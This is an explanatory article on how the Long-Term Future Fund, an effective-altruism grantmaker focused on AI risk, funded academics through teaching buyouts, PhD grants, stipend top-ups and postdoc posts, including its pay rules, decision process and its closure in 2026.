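# How the Long-Term Future Fund paid academics: teaching buyouts, PhD stipends and postdoc funding

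## What was the Long-Term Future Fund, and how could it pay an academic?

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) was a charitable fund that ran from 2017 to 2026 and made grants to reduce the risk of global catastrophes. In its later years, it focused mostly on catastrophes that artificial intelligence might cause. It was part of EA Funds, a grantmaking body of effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how money and careers can do the most good. Many of its grants were small and went to individuals. Some went to PhD students or postdocs (researchers on fixed-term posts after a PhD) so that they could teach less, live on more than a university stipend, or take up a research post.

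The fund's name comes from longtermism, the view that improving the distant future is among the most important things people can do now. In December 2020 its managers held an "ask me anything" (AMA) session on the EA Forum, where the Long-Term Future Fund (2020) named advanced AI and pandemics as the risks it cared about most. A donor who went through the list of grants during the AMA estimated that AI had received over half of the total and about 19 times as much as pandemics, which had received five grants worth $114,000. The head of EA Funds replied that this was partly because few people applied with pandemic projects.

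At first, Nick Beckstead chose the grants for both the LTFF and a sister fund for the effective altruism community, and a critic on the EA Forum complained that donors heard little from either. By 2020 the LTFF had a volunteer committee whose members were Matt Wage, Helen Toner, Oliver Habryka, Adam Gleave and Asya Bergal. The fund kept its grantmakers part-time partly on principle. Caleb Parikh, who led the fund at the end, explained in EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* that it relied on people who spent most of their time on the kind of work it funded, such as AI safety research, and only a minority on grants.

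In 2020 these volunteers were giving away about $1.5 million a year, and the fund grew quickly after that. EA Funds' *May 2021* (2021), a payout report (the fund's public account of a set of grants), lists 27 grants worth $1.65 million since the previous November and forecasts spending of $3–8 million for the year. Linchuan Zhang, a fund manager, put the 2022 total at roughly 250 grants worth $10 million. About 45% of that year's funding came from Open Philanthropy, a large foundation now called Coefficient Giving, according to Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023) in *April 2023*, another payout report. The fund and Open Philanthropy also shared staff until 2023, when EA Funds announced that they would separate.

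The LTFF made more than 820 grants over its lifetime, totalling just under $35 million, according to the count EA Funds published when it launched a successor. More than a quarter of the money went out in 2022. The average grant was roughly $42,000, closer to one researcher's living costs for a year than to an organisation's budget.

### How the managers decided

In 2020 the LTFF took applications in rounds, and the managers scored each promising one from −5 to +5, where 0 meant no impact. As a rule, they funded every application with an average score of at least 2.5, without first considering how much money was left.

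Because scores were averaged, one enthusiastic manager could get a proposal funded that colleagues found merely decent, but not easily one that a colleague thought harmful. Suppose that one of five managers scored an application at +5 and the other four at +2. The mean would be 2.6 and the grant would go through, although four of the five had scored it below the threshold. If one of those four had given it −1 instead, the mean would have been 2.0 and the grant would have failed. At the AMA, one of the team called the mechanism near-optimal and wondered about lowering the threshold a little.

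Grantees had to report how they had spent the money. If they applied for a renewal, the fund looked more closely at what the first grant had produced and tended to apply a higher standard. This mattered especially for academic grants, because a PhD takes years and the LTFF typically decided on one grant at a time. In March 2021, however, EA Funds told applicants that it could consider longer commitments.

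EA Funds later replaced the LTFF's rounds with year-round applications for sums from $1,000 to $500,000, and occasionally more. Bergal and colleagues counted an average of 35 applications a month in the second half of 2021 and 90 a month in early 2023. Between January 2022 and April 2023, the managers approved 37.4% of applications. They raised their threshold for funding at the end of 2022, when money for longtermist projects shrank. If they scored applications consistently throughout, the new threshold would have excluded 28% of the grants they had made earlier that year.

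As the fund grew, the full committee stopped voting on each grant. In a second AMA, which Zhang opened in September 2023, Habryka said that in the vast majority of cases one manager evaluated the application and the chair then checked the result. Zhang put the number at two or three people per application. Daniel Eth, a guest manager, added that grants near the threshold, or with more at stake, tended to get more people.

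These accounts may differ less than they seem to, since Habryka's version already involves two people if the chair is included. Bergal and colleagues write that after the assigned manager had gone through the budget, the chair and the director of EA Funds both reviewed the size of the grant. Even so, one manager's judgement now counted for far more than it had in a five-way average. Habryka estimated the whole workforce at about one and a half full-time equivalents for some 250 grants a year.

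The strain lengthened waiting times. On an early version of its application page, EA Funds promised LTFF applicants an answer within six weeks, and typically within three. By September 2023, Zhang estimated that the median wait was about a month and the mean about two months, so some applicants waited much longer. A long wait would have been a problem for an academic who had to arrange cover for a course before term began.

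### Buyouts, top-ups and postdoc salaries

Universities generally pay academics to do research and to teach fixed hours. A teaching buyout is money that releases someone from those teaching hours. For a lecturer, the money usually goes to the department, which hires someone else to teach the course while the lecturer's salary continues. The department has to agree, since only it can reassign the teaching.

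A PhD student's buyout usually works differently. Many students earn part or all of their stipend as teaching assistants, running classes and marking work. If they stop teaching, they lose that pay, and the grant replaces it. Their income may hardly change, but they get back the time they spent teaching. In 2022, the LTFF made a $64,000 grant to free a PhD student from teaching. EA Funds said in March 2021 that few graduate students and postdocs seemed to know this was possible.

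A stipend top-up adds to what the university already pays without changing the person's duties. It needs no substitute teacher and often no decision by the department, though the terms of a studentship may limit outside income. It is harder to assess than a teaching buyout, because a funder can confirm that someone else has taken over a course but must rely mostly on the researcher's own account of how an extra few thousand dollars affected their work. If a student had no stipend, the LTFF could offer a scholarship that provided one.

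Postdoc funding covers all or part of a salary for a fixed term. The university provides a supervisor and an academic affiliation, but the post may not exist without the grant. The cost is correspondingly larger, and funders sometimes share it. In April 2019, for example, the Long-Term Future Fund (2019) split the cost of a two-year position at Harvard with its sister fund for effective altruism projects.

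The LTFF based its offers to individuals partly on a rule of thumb that set pay at about 70% of what the person would earn in industry.

### Paying the person or paying the university

EA Funds could pay either an individual or an academic institution, in almost any country. A donor who gives money directly to a researcher usually gets no tax deduction, because the researcher is not a charity. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), the charity that then handled the LTFF's grants, had set up legal arrangements that let donors make tax-deductible gifts to the fund, which could then pay individuals.

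This simpler arrangement left the grantee with extra expenses. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Things for grant applicants to remember about living expenses* told applicants to expect their own tax bill, probably well above an employee's, because self-employed people pay both the employer's and the worker's contributions. In the United States they might also need to buy health insurance. The LTFF provided no benefits or office. Habryka wrote in the 2023 payout report that self-employed pay should be about 20–40% higher to make up for these differences.

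The direct route didn't necessarily cost more overall, because someone also has to cover the employer's share of payroll tax when a university runs the payroll. A participant in the 2020 AMA worked through the American figures and concluded that a grantee in the same position would be slightly worse off joining an institution, even before the institution took its cut.

That cut is overhead, also called indirect costs, a percentage that a university adds to a grant for expenses such as buildings and administration. The LTFF seems never to have published its own rule on overhead, but two related organisations did. Coefficient Giving's *Policy on Indirect Costs* limits universities to 10% of a project's direct costs. Giving What We Can, which ran the platform through which donors gave to EA Funds, sets the same limit for university projects in its *Policy on indirect costs*. Neither policy shows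 what the LTFF would accept.

Universities may want more than that. Under *Indirect Costs*, a pilot policy that began in November 2025, Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences charges at least 15% on awards from foundations and other nonprofits. For a buyout with $60,000 of direct costs, the funder pays $66,000 at 10% and $69,000 at 15%. If a funder refuses to go above its cap, Harvard accepts the award only if it can recover the difference another way, such as by charging part of a professor's salary to the grant.

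For a top-up, paying the person directly avoided the overhead and most of the paperwork. Money for a lecturer's buyout more or less had to go through the university, because the university was hiring the replacement. Postdoc funding could go to either the university or the researcher, but a researcher whom the LTFF paid directly would not automatically have had an employee's contract, insurance or standing. People at the 2020 AMA also mentioned a middle option, the virtual research institute, which can formally employ independent researchers and usually takes a smaller share of the money than a traditional university.

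### The closure in 2026

EA Funds gave direct grants to individuals lower priority before the LTFF closed. In 2025, after a pause in grantmaking, its *Evaluation Process Update* prioritized charities registered in the US or UK and asked individuals to allow extra time. EA Funds had rejoined CEA in the middle of that year. In spring 2026, EA Funds' new director, Loïc Watine, wrote in an update that each fund needed full-time leadership and that the LTFF would get new leaders, a new strategy and, by default, a new name.

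Instead, the fund closed. Parikh's announcement and the launch post for a replacement are both dated 11 August 2026 on the EA Forum's topic page *Transformative AI Fund* (2026). Parikh wrote that the managers had decided to step back, and that closing the fund was right because donors had trusted those particular people. The official notice, EA Funds' *The Long-Term Future Fund has closed*, attributes the decision to EA Funds. Both accounts can be true, since the parent body was already planning to replace the part-time model.

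Parikh gave several reasons but said that other managers might not share them all. Many more funders now made small grants in AI safety than in 2017. The managers had work they thought more valuable, including Lightcone Commons, Habryka's new funding platform. Parikh also doubted that full-time grantmaking was a good way to develop deep views about a field.

The remaining reason concerns how the LTFF had paid academics. Some of the grants Parikh had been keenest on, including grants to individuals, were legally awkward for CEA. They took up disproportionate time, and Parikh had begun to let what CEA could comfortably process influence which grants to consider. Parikh thought CEA's caution reasonable but did not want to work within it.

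About $3.7 million remained. The managers assigned three-quarters of it, about $2.8 million, to existing LTFF applications and other longtermist projects. Much of that would go through Lightcone Commons, where the managers would keep the final say over the LTFF's share. The other quarter, about $0.9 million, was a seed grant for the new Transformative AI Fund. Lowe Lundin leads that fund's full-time team, and Parikh is an adviser.

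The new fund has a narrower remit, centred on AI, but still accepts applications from individuals. EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* gives the typical grant as $10,000 to $150,000, which would cover most buyouts and top-ups. Giving What We Can had relied on the LTFF for its recommendations since 2023, but its *Effective Altruism Funds* says that its verdict on the LTFF does not carry over to the new fund.

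## Why pay academics, and how much?

At the Long-Term Future Fund's December 2020 AMA, a participant asked what the team would be excited to fund, including projects nobody had applied for. Jonas Vollmer, who headed EA Funds and advised the LTFF but was not one of its managers, listed some quick ideas, starting with more teaching buyouts. He thought many longtermist academics could probably get a buyout but weren't considering it. He also listed research assistants for academics and fees to make research papers free to read.

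Vollmer said that over the next three to ten years the fund could substantially expand its grants for buyouts, scholarships, research assistants, starting new projects and top-ups for poorly paid academics. Vollmer suggested that the LTFF might aim to give away $15 million a year by 2025, about ten times what it was then spending. This was a personal view rather than an agreed plan.

Vollmer didn't say how many academics might want a buyout, but other remarks at the AMA make the guess plausible. The team said that many people were shy about asking for money or wrongly assumed they weren't good enough, and that an application should take only one to four hours. If these reasons kept academics from applying, the fund could have made more such grants just by encouraging them to apply.

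A teaching buyout made sense only if the fund already wanted more of the academic's research. One team member said the fund had turned down several professors, including one with tens of thousands of citations, mainly because their projects had little to do with the long-term future.

Adam Gleave, a fund manager, made a broader case for "buying extra time for people already doing great work". Gleave noted that many academic jobs pay badly, especially outside the United States, and thought that experienced researchers were scarce. In Gleave's view, most AI safety organisations could grow by only 10–30% a year while mentoring new staff properly, and freeing up senior people's time might at best double that rate. Gleave also thought that money was a poor way to change what researchers worked on, but that it could keep those already doing good work from running short.

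### Gleave's rule

Gleave proposed a general rule for how much to pay such people. If the fund would happily pay someone Y per year to do the work independently, and their employer already pays them X per year to do it, the fund should be willing to pay the difference, Y − X, if the applicant has a good plan for the money.

In a hypothetical case, a university pays a researcher $55,000 a year to study how to detect engineered viruses. If the same person applied to do this work independently, the LTFF would pay $90,000. Under Gleave's rule, the fund should be willing to add $35,000 to the university salary. The researcher would earn $90,000 either way, but the fund would pay only $35,000 by topping up the salary.

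A top-up calculation has to compare the fund's rate and the academic's salary for the same work. Suppose a lecturer earns $60,000 and spends half their time on research that the fund would support at $90,000 a year full-time. The fund's rate for that half is $45,000 and the salary already covers $30,000, so the top-up is $15,000. Subtracting the whole salary from the full-time rate would give $30,000, which would in effect pay the lecturer extra for teaching.

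One advantage of the rule is that it removes a reason to leave the university. Without a top-up, the virus researcher could earn $35,000 more by leaving for an independent grant. The fund would then pay the whole $90,000 for roughly the same research, and the researcher would lose their colleagues and laboratory.

### What the extra money buys

If the researcher would have stayed at the university on $55,000, however, most of the work would have happened anyway. The top-up then buys only the improvement that the extra income makes possible. Gleave acknowledged that money has diminishing returns and didn't want longtermists competing over Veblen goods, luxuries that people value partly because they are expensive. Gleave had in mind a comfortable home office, a modern computer, takeaway meals, cleaners, and enough savings to avoid financial worry.

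Some of these do buy time, since an hour that a cleaner saves can go to research. Others may help a researcher concentrate, though how much depends on the person. Gleave knew people who worked happily on a laptop in bed and lived on Soylent, a meal-replacement drink, but he expected that he would burn out quickly if he did the same. People with dependants might need more still. Because a good plan was required, a manager could ask what the money would change.

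The AMA contains one rough estimate of the effect. A manager who was asked how to spend a hypothetical $1 billion guessed that even well-funded organisations could have 10–20% more impact if they invested twice as much in their staff, for instance by paying for assistants or letting people rent close to the office. The guess was about organisations, and a top-up for a poorly paid academic might have a larger effect.

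Still, the figure can be applied to the invented researcher. Suppose a year of their work is worth exactly $90,000 to the fund. A 10–20% improvement is worth $9,000–18,000, well short of the $35,000 top-up. To break even, the grant must also reduce the chance that the researcher leaves the field. If that chance is p without the grant and zero with it, and the grant also makes the researcher 10% more productive, the expected gain is:

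$9,000 + $90,000 × p

This reaches $35,000 when p is about 29%. With a 20% improvement, the required chance falls to about 19%. A computer scientist whom technology companies are trying to hire might well be that likely to leave, but this is less obvious for a philosopher with a permanent post, even one on a low salary.

The fund could also spend the money on someone else. In the Long-Term Future Fund (2023) AMA, Daniel Eth estimated that funding one more AI alignment researcher would cost about $100,000 a year, nearly three times the top-up in the example. Eth added that much of the expected benefit came from the chance that the newcomer would be surprisingly good. A top-up for an established researcher offers less of that upside, but its results are easier to predict.

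A buyout is easier to justify on these terms because it frees identifiable hours. In another invented case, a department charges $12,000 to replace a lecturer on a course that takes 150 hours a year, so each freed hour costs $80. If the lecturer currently spends 800 hours a year on research, the buyout could increase that by almost 19%. If a third of the freed time goes to committee work or unrelated papers, the lecturer still gains 100 hours of research at $120 an hour.

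A teaching buyout would suit a well-paid professor with a heavy teaching load. It doesn't change the academic's own income, so it helps less if low pay would make them leave, and a badly paid researcher who hardly teaches would be better off with a top-up.

Research assistants, the other item on Vollmer's list, can also save a researcher time, but someone has to find and supervise them. Asya Bergal said at the AMA that many altruistic people, Bergal included, were irrationally frugal and felt awkward asking for an assistant or a slightly better desk. Bergal would have been happy to fund both. Another contributor had hired many virtual and personal assistants and found that more than half took up more time than they saved. Research assistants may do better, since academics can often recruit them from their own students, but an academic does not necessarily gain an hour for every hour of help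 a grant pays for.

### The 70% heuristic

Gleave's rule leaves open how to set Y. In the April 2023 payout report, Caleb Parikh described the method that managers commonly used, especially for new and unproven grantees. The manager first estimated what the applicant would earn for similar work in industry where they planned to live. If the request was close to 70% of that figure, the manager usually accepted it. Otherwise, the manager considered adjusting the amount based on factors such as the applicant's track record, and was more willing to cut a high request than to raise a low one.

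For someone who could earn $150,000 in industry, the benchmark is $105,000. Parikh wanted grantees to be able to move into important work without a huge sacrifice, but also wanted to save money and discourage "grifters". Oliver Habryka similarly argued that talented people would go into industry if the fund paid too little, and that paying too much might attract people who expected little supervision and thought they could get away with showing little progress. A known benchmark also let applicants work out what to ask for without much negotiation.

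Managers made exceptions at both ends of the pay scale. One guest manager said that a person who could earn $300,000 would probably get less than 70% of it, while someone whose alternative paid $50,000 might reasonably get the full amount or more. The applicant's needs and the quality of the research mattered too. Habryka was also reconsidering the whole approach after the 2022 collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founders had been major donors to effective altruism. Lower stipends would have made the fund's grantees less vulnerable to such shocks, but the fund would have lost some of them.

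The heuristic fits graduate students badly. In technical fields, industry may pay several times what a university pays a PhD student. A student with a $40,000 stipend might be able to earn $150,000 at a technology company. If Y in Gleave's rule is 70% of the industry salary, the top-up comes to $65,000, which is more than the stipend. For a philosophy student, it isn't clear which industry job counts as similar work.

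A student also receives benefits that the calculation leaves out, such as supervision and, eventually, a degree. The 70% figure made the most sense for independent researchers, who had no employer and depended on the grant for nearly everything.

### Weighing a high request against academic norms

Linchuan Zhang, posting as Linch (2023), gave the fullest account of this problem on 5 September 2023 in *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)*. Asked what the managers disagreed about, Zhang mentioned strong applications that requested unusually high stipends. Managers disagreed about whether to approve them and which principle to apply.

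One approach was to consider only a grant's expected value. A manager had described something like this in the comments on the April 2023 payout report. If an application cost twice as much as a grant barely worth making, this manager would ask whether it was better than two of those grants. Other managers might put more weight on fairness among grantees, or on grantees and managers making equal sacrifices. Zhang also mentioned wanting to respect pay norms in other fields and to avoid worsening power dynamics.

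Zhang then sketched how a manager might consider a graduate student's request. The 70% policy would suggest a very high stipend. That would be far above academic norms and much more expensive than following them, since universities often compensate graduate students partly in ways other than money.

But the LTFF's grantees often valued those other rewards less than a typical student did. Most didn't want to become professors, and they cared less about academic prestige. Many had gone to graduate school mainly because it was one of the few places to get good technical mentorship in fields close to AI safety.

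Paying academics the fund's normal rate would be "defecting" on academic norms, and it would look odd and attract attention. But if the fund kept to the low stipends common in computer science, its academic grantees would earn less than its other grantees, even when their work was more valuable. Zhang ended the sequence with an "etc." and didn't choose a figure. Zhang was illustrating how the discussion might go and didn't tie the example to a particular grant.

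Students' motives support a higher stipend only up to a point. If students went to graduate school for the mentorship, the university was giving them something they valued, even if they didn't care about the title of doctor. An independent researcher would have to find that mentorship elsewhere or do without it. This could justify paying the student somewhat less in cash, but it doesn't show that the ordinary stipend is the right amount, particularly if the student is struggling to live on it.

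The pay gap between students and other grantees affects incentives as well as fairness. If the student in the earlier example gets no top-up but could receive $105,000 for independent work, they would earn $65,000 more by dropping out. A fund that wanted students to finish their training would have a reason to narrow that gap, even if it didn't close it.

### Why not pay academic rates?

A reader commenting on the April 2023 payout report said that most of the individual grantees seemed to be doing academic-style research. The reader asked why the fund didn't offer grantees roughly what they would earn in academia, and linked to the University of California's salary scale.

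One commenter replied that much of professors' compensation comes as prestige and tenure. The LTFF could offer only money, which made it more like an industry employer.

Others questioned whether the salary scale was a good guide to what professors earned. One commenter looked up a computer science professor at Berkeley and found a salary of over $300,000, not counting outside consulting. Another did the same and found about $150,000 for someone who seemed to be a second-year assistant professor. The scale also covered all ten University of California campuses, most in places cheaper than the Bay Area. But one participant accepted that famous professors were a poor comparison, since most of the fund's grantees were between graduate school and the early years of a professorship.

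Independent researchers give up the security and prestige of a university post, so an academic salary alone would leave them worse off than an academic. That is a good reason not to pay them on an academic scale. The same reasoning counts against large top-ups for people who stay at a university, because they keep those benefits. It applies less to postdocs, who may have to find another job within a year or two, than to tenured professors.

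## What did the grants pay for, and what came of them?

Most of the LTFF's grants to academics went to students, and more of them paid for tuition or living costs than for release from teaching. Bergal et al. and Zhang, Parikh et al. described about 390 grants made between January 2022 and April 2024. They described 27 of these (7%) as supporting work towards a PhD or master's degree, or releasing someone from teaching. Eighteen went to PhD students, eight to master's students and one to a university on behalf of a faculty member. The 27 grants totalled about $850,000.

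The true share was probably higher, because this count misses academics whose descriptions mention only a research topic. It also leaves out 65 grantees who asked the fund not to report their grants publicly. Even if all 65 were academics, which is very unlikely, including them would raise the share only to about 20%.

Academic grants made up a larger share of the fund's grantmaking when it was smaller. In May 2021, EA Funds reported $1.65 million in grants, and a third of that money went to four grants for PhD study and one for a new university laboratory. PhD students received about 6% of the grants listed between January 2022 and April 2023, and under 2% of those listed over the following year. Later grants are in EA Funds' *Grants Database*, which runs to 2025 and covers 1,591 grants from all of the organisation's funds.

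### Release from teaching

Only four of the published grants were clearly for release from teaching, and three of those went to students. Joel Becker, a first-year economics PhD student at New York University, received $42,000 in 2021 to replace three years of teaching pay, at $14,000 a year, and leave time for research on forecasting.

Ozzie Gooen, the guest manager who assessed the application, thought Becker could become a successful academic but had doubts about the research. Becker's projects were fairly standard for academic forecasting, which made it easier to find advisers. Gooen expected the most valuable work to combine theory with advanced software, and found many of the laboratory experiments in the literature unrealistic. The grant's value would therefore depend largely on what Becker did afterwards. About eighteen months later, the LTFF gave Becker another $27,248 for five months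 of work on helping civilisation withstand catastrophes. This was closer to the fund's purpose, but the listing doesn't say what happened to the PhD.

Daniel Herrmann received the largest grant of this kind, $64,000, in October 2022. Herrmann was writing a PhD on embedded agency, the problem of how an agent can reason about a world it is part of. In February 2022, an anonymous master's student received $10,800 to finish a thesis and begin AI safety research. The fund published only a line about each grant.

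The only faculty member was Nathaniel Sharadin at the University of Hong Kong. In January 2024 the fund paid the university $33,000 to release Sharadin from undergraduate teaching and to support a workshop for Chinese and Western AI safety researchers. Sharadin was to use the freed time to teach AI safety on a new master's programme instead.

A grant to the philosopher Steve Petersen may have been a second faculty buyout. The $20,815 he received in August 2022 would cover two courses, one per semester, at about $10,400 each, but the fund's listing describes the grant only as a research stipend for work on agency and AI safety.

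In 2021 the LTFF also gave Anton Korinek, an economist and associate professor at the University of Virginia, $71,500 to turn a graduate course on the economics of transformative AI into a free online one. The budget included his time and a student assistant. Korinek's target for the first run was 50 students. Asya Bergal hoped the course would draw able economists into longtermist work, but thought there was a significant chance that the first run would achieve little.

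The fund turned down at least one teaching buyout. David Reber, a PhD student at Columbia University, received $20,000 in late 2021 to outsource tasks and use the time saved to read about AI safety and find mentors, but the grant didn't cover his teaching. Evan Hubinger, the manager responsible, explains in *December 2021* (Bergal, Habryka and colleagues) that the managers thought teaching was probably somewhat valuable to Reber at that stage, and that they weren't sure enough about Reber's research to pay for a full buyout.

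Oliver Habryka took a different view of teaching in the case of David Manheim, who already had a PhD and a record of research on catastrophic risks. Habryka supported an $80,000 grant in 2021 partly because Manheim might otherwise have had to take unrelated work, such as teaching at a university. The two decisions are compatible because a new student learns something by teaching and has less to lose from it than an experienced researcher with good projects waiting.

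### Paying for a PhD

The fund's most fully explained PhD grant went to Richard Ngo, a former research engineer at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. The grant, described in the fund's November 2020 payout report, covered up to $150,000 in tuition and living expenses during a three-year PhD at Cambridge in the philosophy of machine learning (Long-Term Future Fund, 2020). Ngo had applied after the usual funding deadline and would otherwise have had to wait another year for university money. Ngo was also applying elsewhere and agreed to return part of the grant if those applications succeeded.

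Bergal recommended the grant mainly because of Ngo's earlier philosophical work. Ngo had written a report on why artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's, might threaten humanity's survival. Bergal thought the report was the best statement of that argument. Bergal wanted Ngo to do philosophy full-time, and staying at DeepMind would have meant doing mostly engineering.

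The proposed thesis was about the analogy between the development of human intelligence and that of AGI. Ngo argued that people's expectations of future AI, for example that it would pursue large-scale goals, mostly rested on loose comparisons with humans. Some people had tried to be more exact by treating AI as maximising a utility function, a numerical measure of how good each outcome is, but critics replied that this model often didn't apply. Ngo expected cognitive science and the study of evolution to supply concepts that were less precise but more useful for predicting what AGI would do. Bergal agreed and published no reservations.

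Even by Bergal's account, the grant may have made less difference than its size suggests. If Ngo would have found university funding a year later, the LTFF's $150,000 let Ngo start earlier, but much of it replaced funding Ngo would have received elsewhere. Neither of the two large payout reports covering 2022 to early 2024 describes what came of the PhD.

Adam Gleave, who assessed many of the fund's PhD applications, wrote in May 2021 that the LTFF's PhD grants had probably most often let people start sooner without changing their long-run careers. Gleave still saw a strong case for such grants, because a PhD teaches research skills and provides a useful credential. The main worry was adverse selection. Talented students can usually get money from governments, universities or their supervisors, so the people who apply to a small charitable fund are disproportionately those other funders have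 rejected.

Amon Elders received $250,000, the largest grant to a PhD student in these reports, to work on AI safety with the machine-learning researcher Michael Osborne. Elders was ineligible for most British funding after Brexit, and waiting for the remaining schemes would have meant a year's delay. Elders also had five offers, including from Oxford and Cambridge, so the lack of other funding was weak evidence about the quality of the application. Gleave still worried that Elders might choose a topic with no bearing on the long-term future and find it hard to switch later.

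Other students also needed money for practical reasons. Toby Bonvoisin's offer from Oxford came too late for other funding to cover the first seven months. Chad DeChant had changed supervisors to study how AI agents can report their own actions accurately, and the new supervisor had no grant to pay for the final year. The table lists these and other PhD grants from the fund's payout reports.

| Student | Date | Amount | What it paid for |
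|---|---|---|---|
| Amon Elders | 2021 | $250,000 | A computer science PhD focused on AI safety |
| Toby Bonvoisin | 2021 | $18,000 | Seven months of an Oxford doctorate on how viruses spread in hospitals |
| Aryeh Englander | 2021 | $100,000 | Pay lost by working half-time during an AI PhD |
| Chad DeChant | 2021 | $90,000 | Completion of a computer science PhD at Columbia |
| Ross Graham | 2022 | $60,000 | Completion of a dissertation on public attitudes to existential risk |
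| Anonymous | 2022 | $139,000 | 25 months of dissertation work on what constrains AI research |
| Hunar Batra | 2023 | $66,046 | One year of a computer science PhD at Oxford |
| Cole Wyeth | 2023 | $50,000 | One year of a computer science PhD at the University of Waterloo |

The managers were most openly doubtful about the grant to Aryeh Englander, who worked at Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory (APL), a large research centre that does much of its work for the US government. *July 2021* (Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, 2021) reports that Hubinger judged the grant "quite marginal", because it would take Englander away from possibly useful work at APL and the PhD would come from a university with little name recognition elsewhere. But APL required a PhD to lead an AI safety project, and Englander planned to stay. Hubinger decided it was worth paying to put someone knowledgeable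 about AI safety in that position.

### Topping up a stipend

Gleave also made the fund's most explicit estimate of what a top-up would buy. In 2021, an anonymous Oxford PhD student living on £15,000 a year (about $21,000 at the time) received $41,869 for the third and fourth years of the degree. The student planned to spend it on a home office, a cleaning service and meal replacements, among other things. Gleave estimated that an extra $20,000 a year would give a student in this position another two to eight hours of productive work a week, which comes to $50–200 per additional hour over a 50-week year.

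Gleave would have been very happy to pay $50 for an hour of a typical junior AI safety researcher's time, slightly in favour of paying $100, and leaning against paying $200. For a particular person, these prices could be four times higher or lower. The student's grant was therefore a good purchase across most of the estimated range, but not at the pessimistic end. The number of extra hours was also a guess.

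Gleave had another reason to favour people already in the field. For the same total output, Gleave preferred ten researchers who each produced 1.1 units of research to eleven who each produced one, because a smaller group spends less time keeping up with one another and more productive researchers improve the field's reputation.

This argument depends on the student eventually doing relevant research. The Oxford student had published well, but none of that work directly improved the long-term future. Gleave thought there was about a 25% chance that the student would not move to more relevant work within three years, and expected to regret the grant if that happened.

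In 2020 another anonymous PhD student received up to $40,000. University pay was so low that the student couldn't afford a new laptop and was at greater risk of burning out. Because it was the fund's first anonymous grant, the managers asked Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher with no connection to the fund, to review it. Shah thought the grant clearly deserved funding. Shah's main concern, a minor one, was that the student might not work on safety after graduating.

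Many later top-ups were much smaller. In May 2022 Josiah Lopez-Wild received $2,500 for a computer to use on a summer fellowship, and an $8,000 PhD scholarship the following January. Ondrej Bajgar received $11,579 to cover two years of an AI safety PhD at Oxford, less than a third of what the anonymous Oxford student had received for the same length of time.

### Postdocs and a new laboratory

In 2019, the LTFF and its sister fund together paid for Lucius Caviola's postdoc at Harvard. The LTFF granted $50,000 for Caviola to work with the psychologist Joshua Greene on the psychology of effective altruism and longtermism. It gave few reasons beyond the topic and the good opinion of an academic whom the managers trusted. The funds shared the cost because the research on longtermism suited the LTFF and the research on effective altruism suited its sister fund.

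Some grants to postdocs paid for a project rather than a position. Brad Saad, a philosopher at Rutgers University, received $3,500 in 2021 to study the possible risk to humanity that the world is a computer simulation and whoever runs it might switch it off. Gleave called the hypothesis highly speculative but thought its consequences worth considering.

The case for funding David Krueger's laboratory was much more detailed. Krueger had just joined the faculty at Cambridge and had helped write several well-known AI safety research agendas. In 2021 the LTFF granted up to $200,000 for PhD students and computing equipment. It expected to recover up to $120,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, another funder that was likely to support Krueger. That would have reduced the LTFF's own cost to $80,000.

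Gleave thought that only one university laboratory, the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley, had enough people working on technical AI safety. Many students who cared about the subject joined laboratories that worked on something else. Gleave estimated that training in a dedicated group would save each of them six months to a year of reading and orientation after graduation.

At the time, much of the AI safety field consisted of people influenced by effective altruism. The largest possible benefit, and one of the least certain, was that a laboratory at a leading university could recruit students who had never heard of effective altruism and might change how senior colleagues thought. Gleave expected this to work much less well outside the top 20 or so universities, where fewer strong students apply. Cambridge was in that group, although Gleave would have been even more excited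 by Stanford or MIT.

Krueger also needed money for students and computing. He received the job offer after many funding deadlines had passed, so prospective students couldn't apply for most scholarships that year. The department had about two graphics processors per student, and a current student confirmed to Gleave that the shortage limited experiments and wasted time.

The fund didn't restrict how Krueger could spend the money, so it might have ended up paying for a student it would have turned down. Gleave accepted this because Krueger needed to make offers quickly and had good reason to choose strong students. Gleave also recognised that supervisors might soon become less scarce, which would make the laboratory less important, but thought the short-term benefits still "(barely)" justified the grant.

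Later grants provide some evidence that the laboratory did what Gleave had hoped. Bergal and colleagues reported that Dmitrii Krasheninnikov, one of Krueger's PhD students, received $85,530 in July 2021 to become more productive. Gleave was particularly pleased that Krasheninnikov's interests matched Krueger's. In 2022 the fund paid $12,321 for Alan Chan to visit Krueger for four months and evaluate language models. Gabriel Mukobi, a Stanford student whom the fund later supported, had also interned there. These cases show that the laboratory was training people in AI safety, but not that it saved them a year or brought in many students from outside effective altruism.

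### What the fund learned afterwards

Mukobi's grant is one of the few academic grants with a published outcome. In 2023, the fund awarded Mukobi $40,680 towards tuition for a master's degree in computer science. Some managers doubted the proposed research and were unsure how valuable master's degrees were in general. But they thought Mukobi was more self-motivated than the typical graduate of MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers.

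Zhang and colleagues later reported that Mukobi had produced several publications, and had applied to six PhD programmes and got into four. Mukobi graduated in March instead of June, so part of the grant was left over. The grant replaced part-time jobs, and the time saved probably explains some of the progress. The PhD offers are weaker evidence of the grant's effect, since Mukobi already had top grades and experience in alignment research.

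The fund gave Alexander Turner three grants of $30,000 between 2019 and 2021, during Turner's PhD research on how to stop AI systems from causing unwanted side effects and why they might seek power. In 2022 it added $31,500 to Turner's stipend for a research fellowship at CHAI.

Habryka doubted that the research would solve the main problems of AI alignment, but recommended the first of these grants partly because other researchers were more enthusiastic. By 2020 Habryka had become less sceptical, and other researchers were reporting that Turner's work had changed their thinking. In the April 2023 payout report, Habryka wrote that the grants to Turner were probably among the LTFF's best in recent years, while still disagreeing with much of the research direction. Habryka regretted that Turner had presented the power-seeking results too formally, which led people to overestimate their strength,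 and Turner seemed to regret this too.

Habryka's revised judgement is more informative than a list of publications because his earlier view of the research was unfavourable. But it is still the opinion of the manager who had recommended the funding. Renewals also did not always involve much new scrutiny. For the 2021 grant, Habryka relied mainly on the two earlier evaluations.

In 2021 Nick Wilson, a public health professor at the University of Otago in New Zealand, received $27,000 to hire a researcher for a study of which islands might survive a catastrophe that blocked sunlight. The team finished the study and released two preprints. The researchers found that some islands could probably feed their populations through a nuclear winter, but that food alone might not sustain a technological society if trade collapsed. Gleave reported the findings but did not say whether any government had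 used them.

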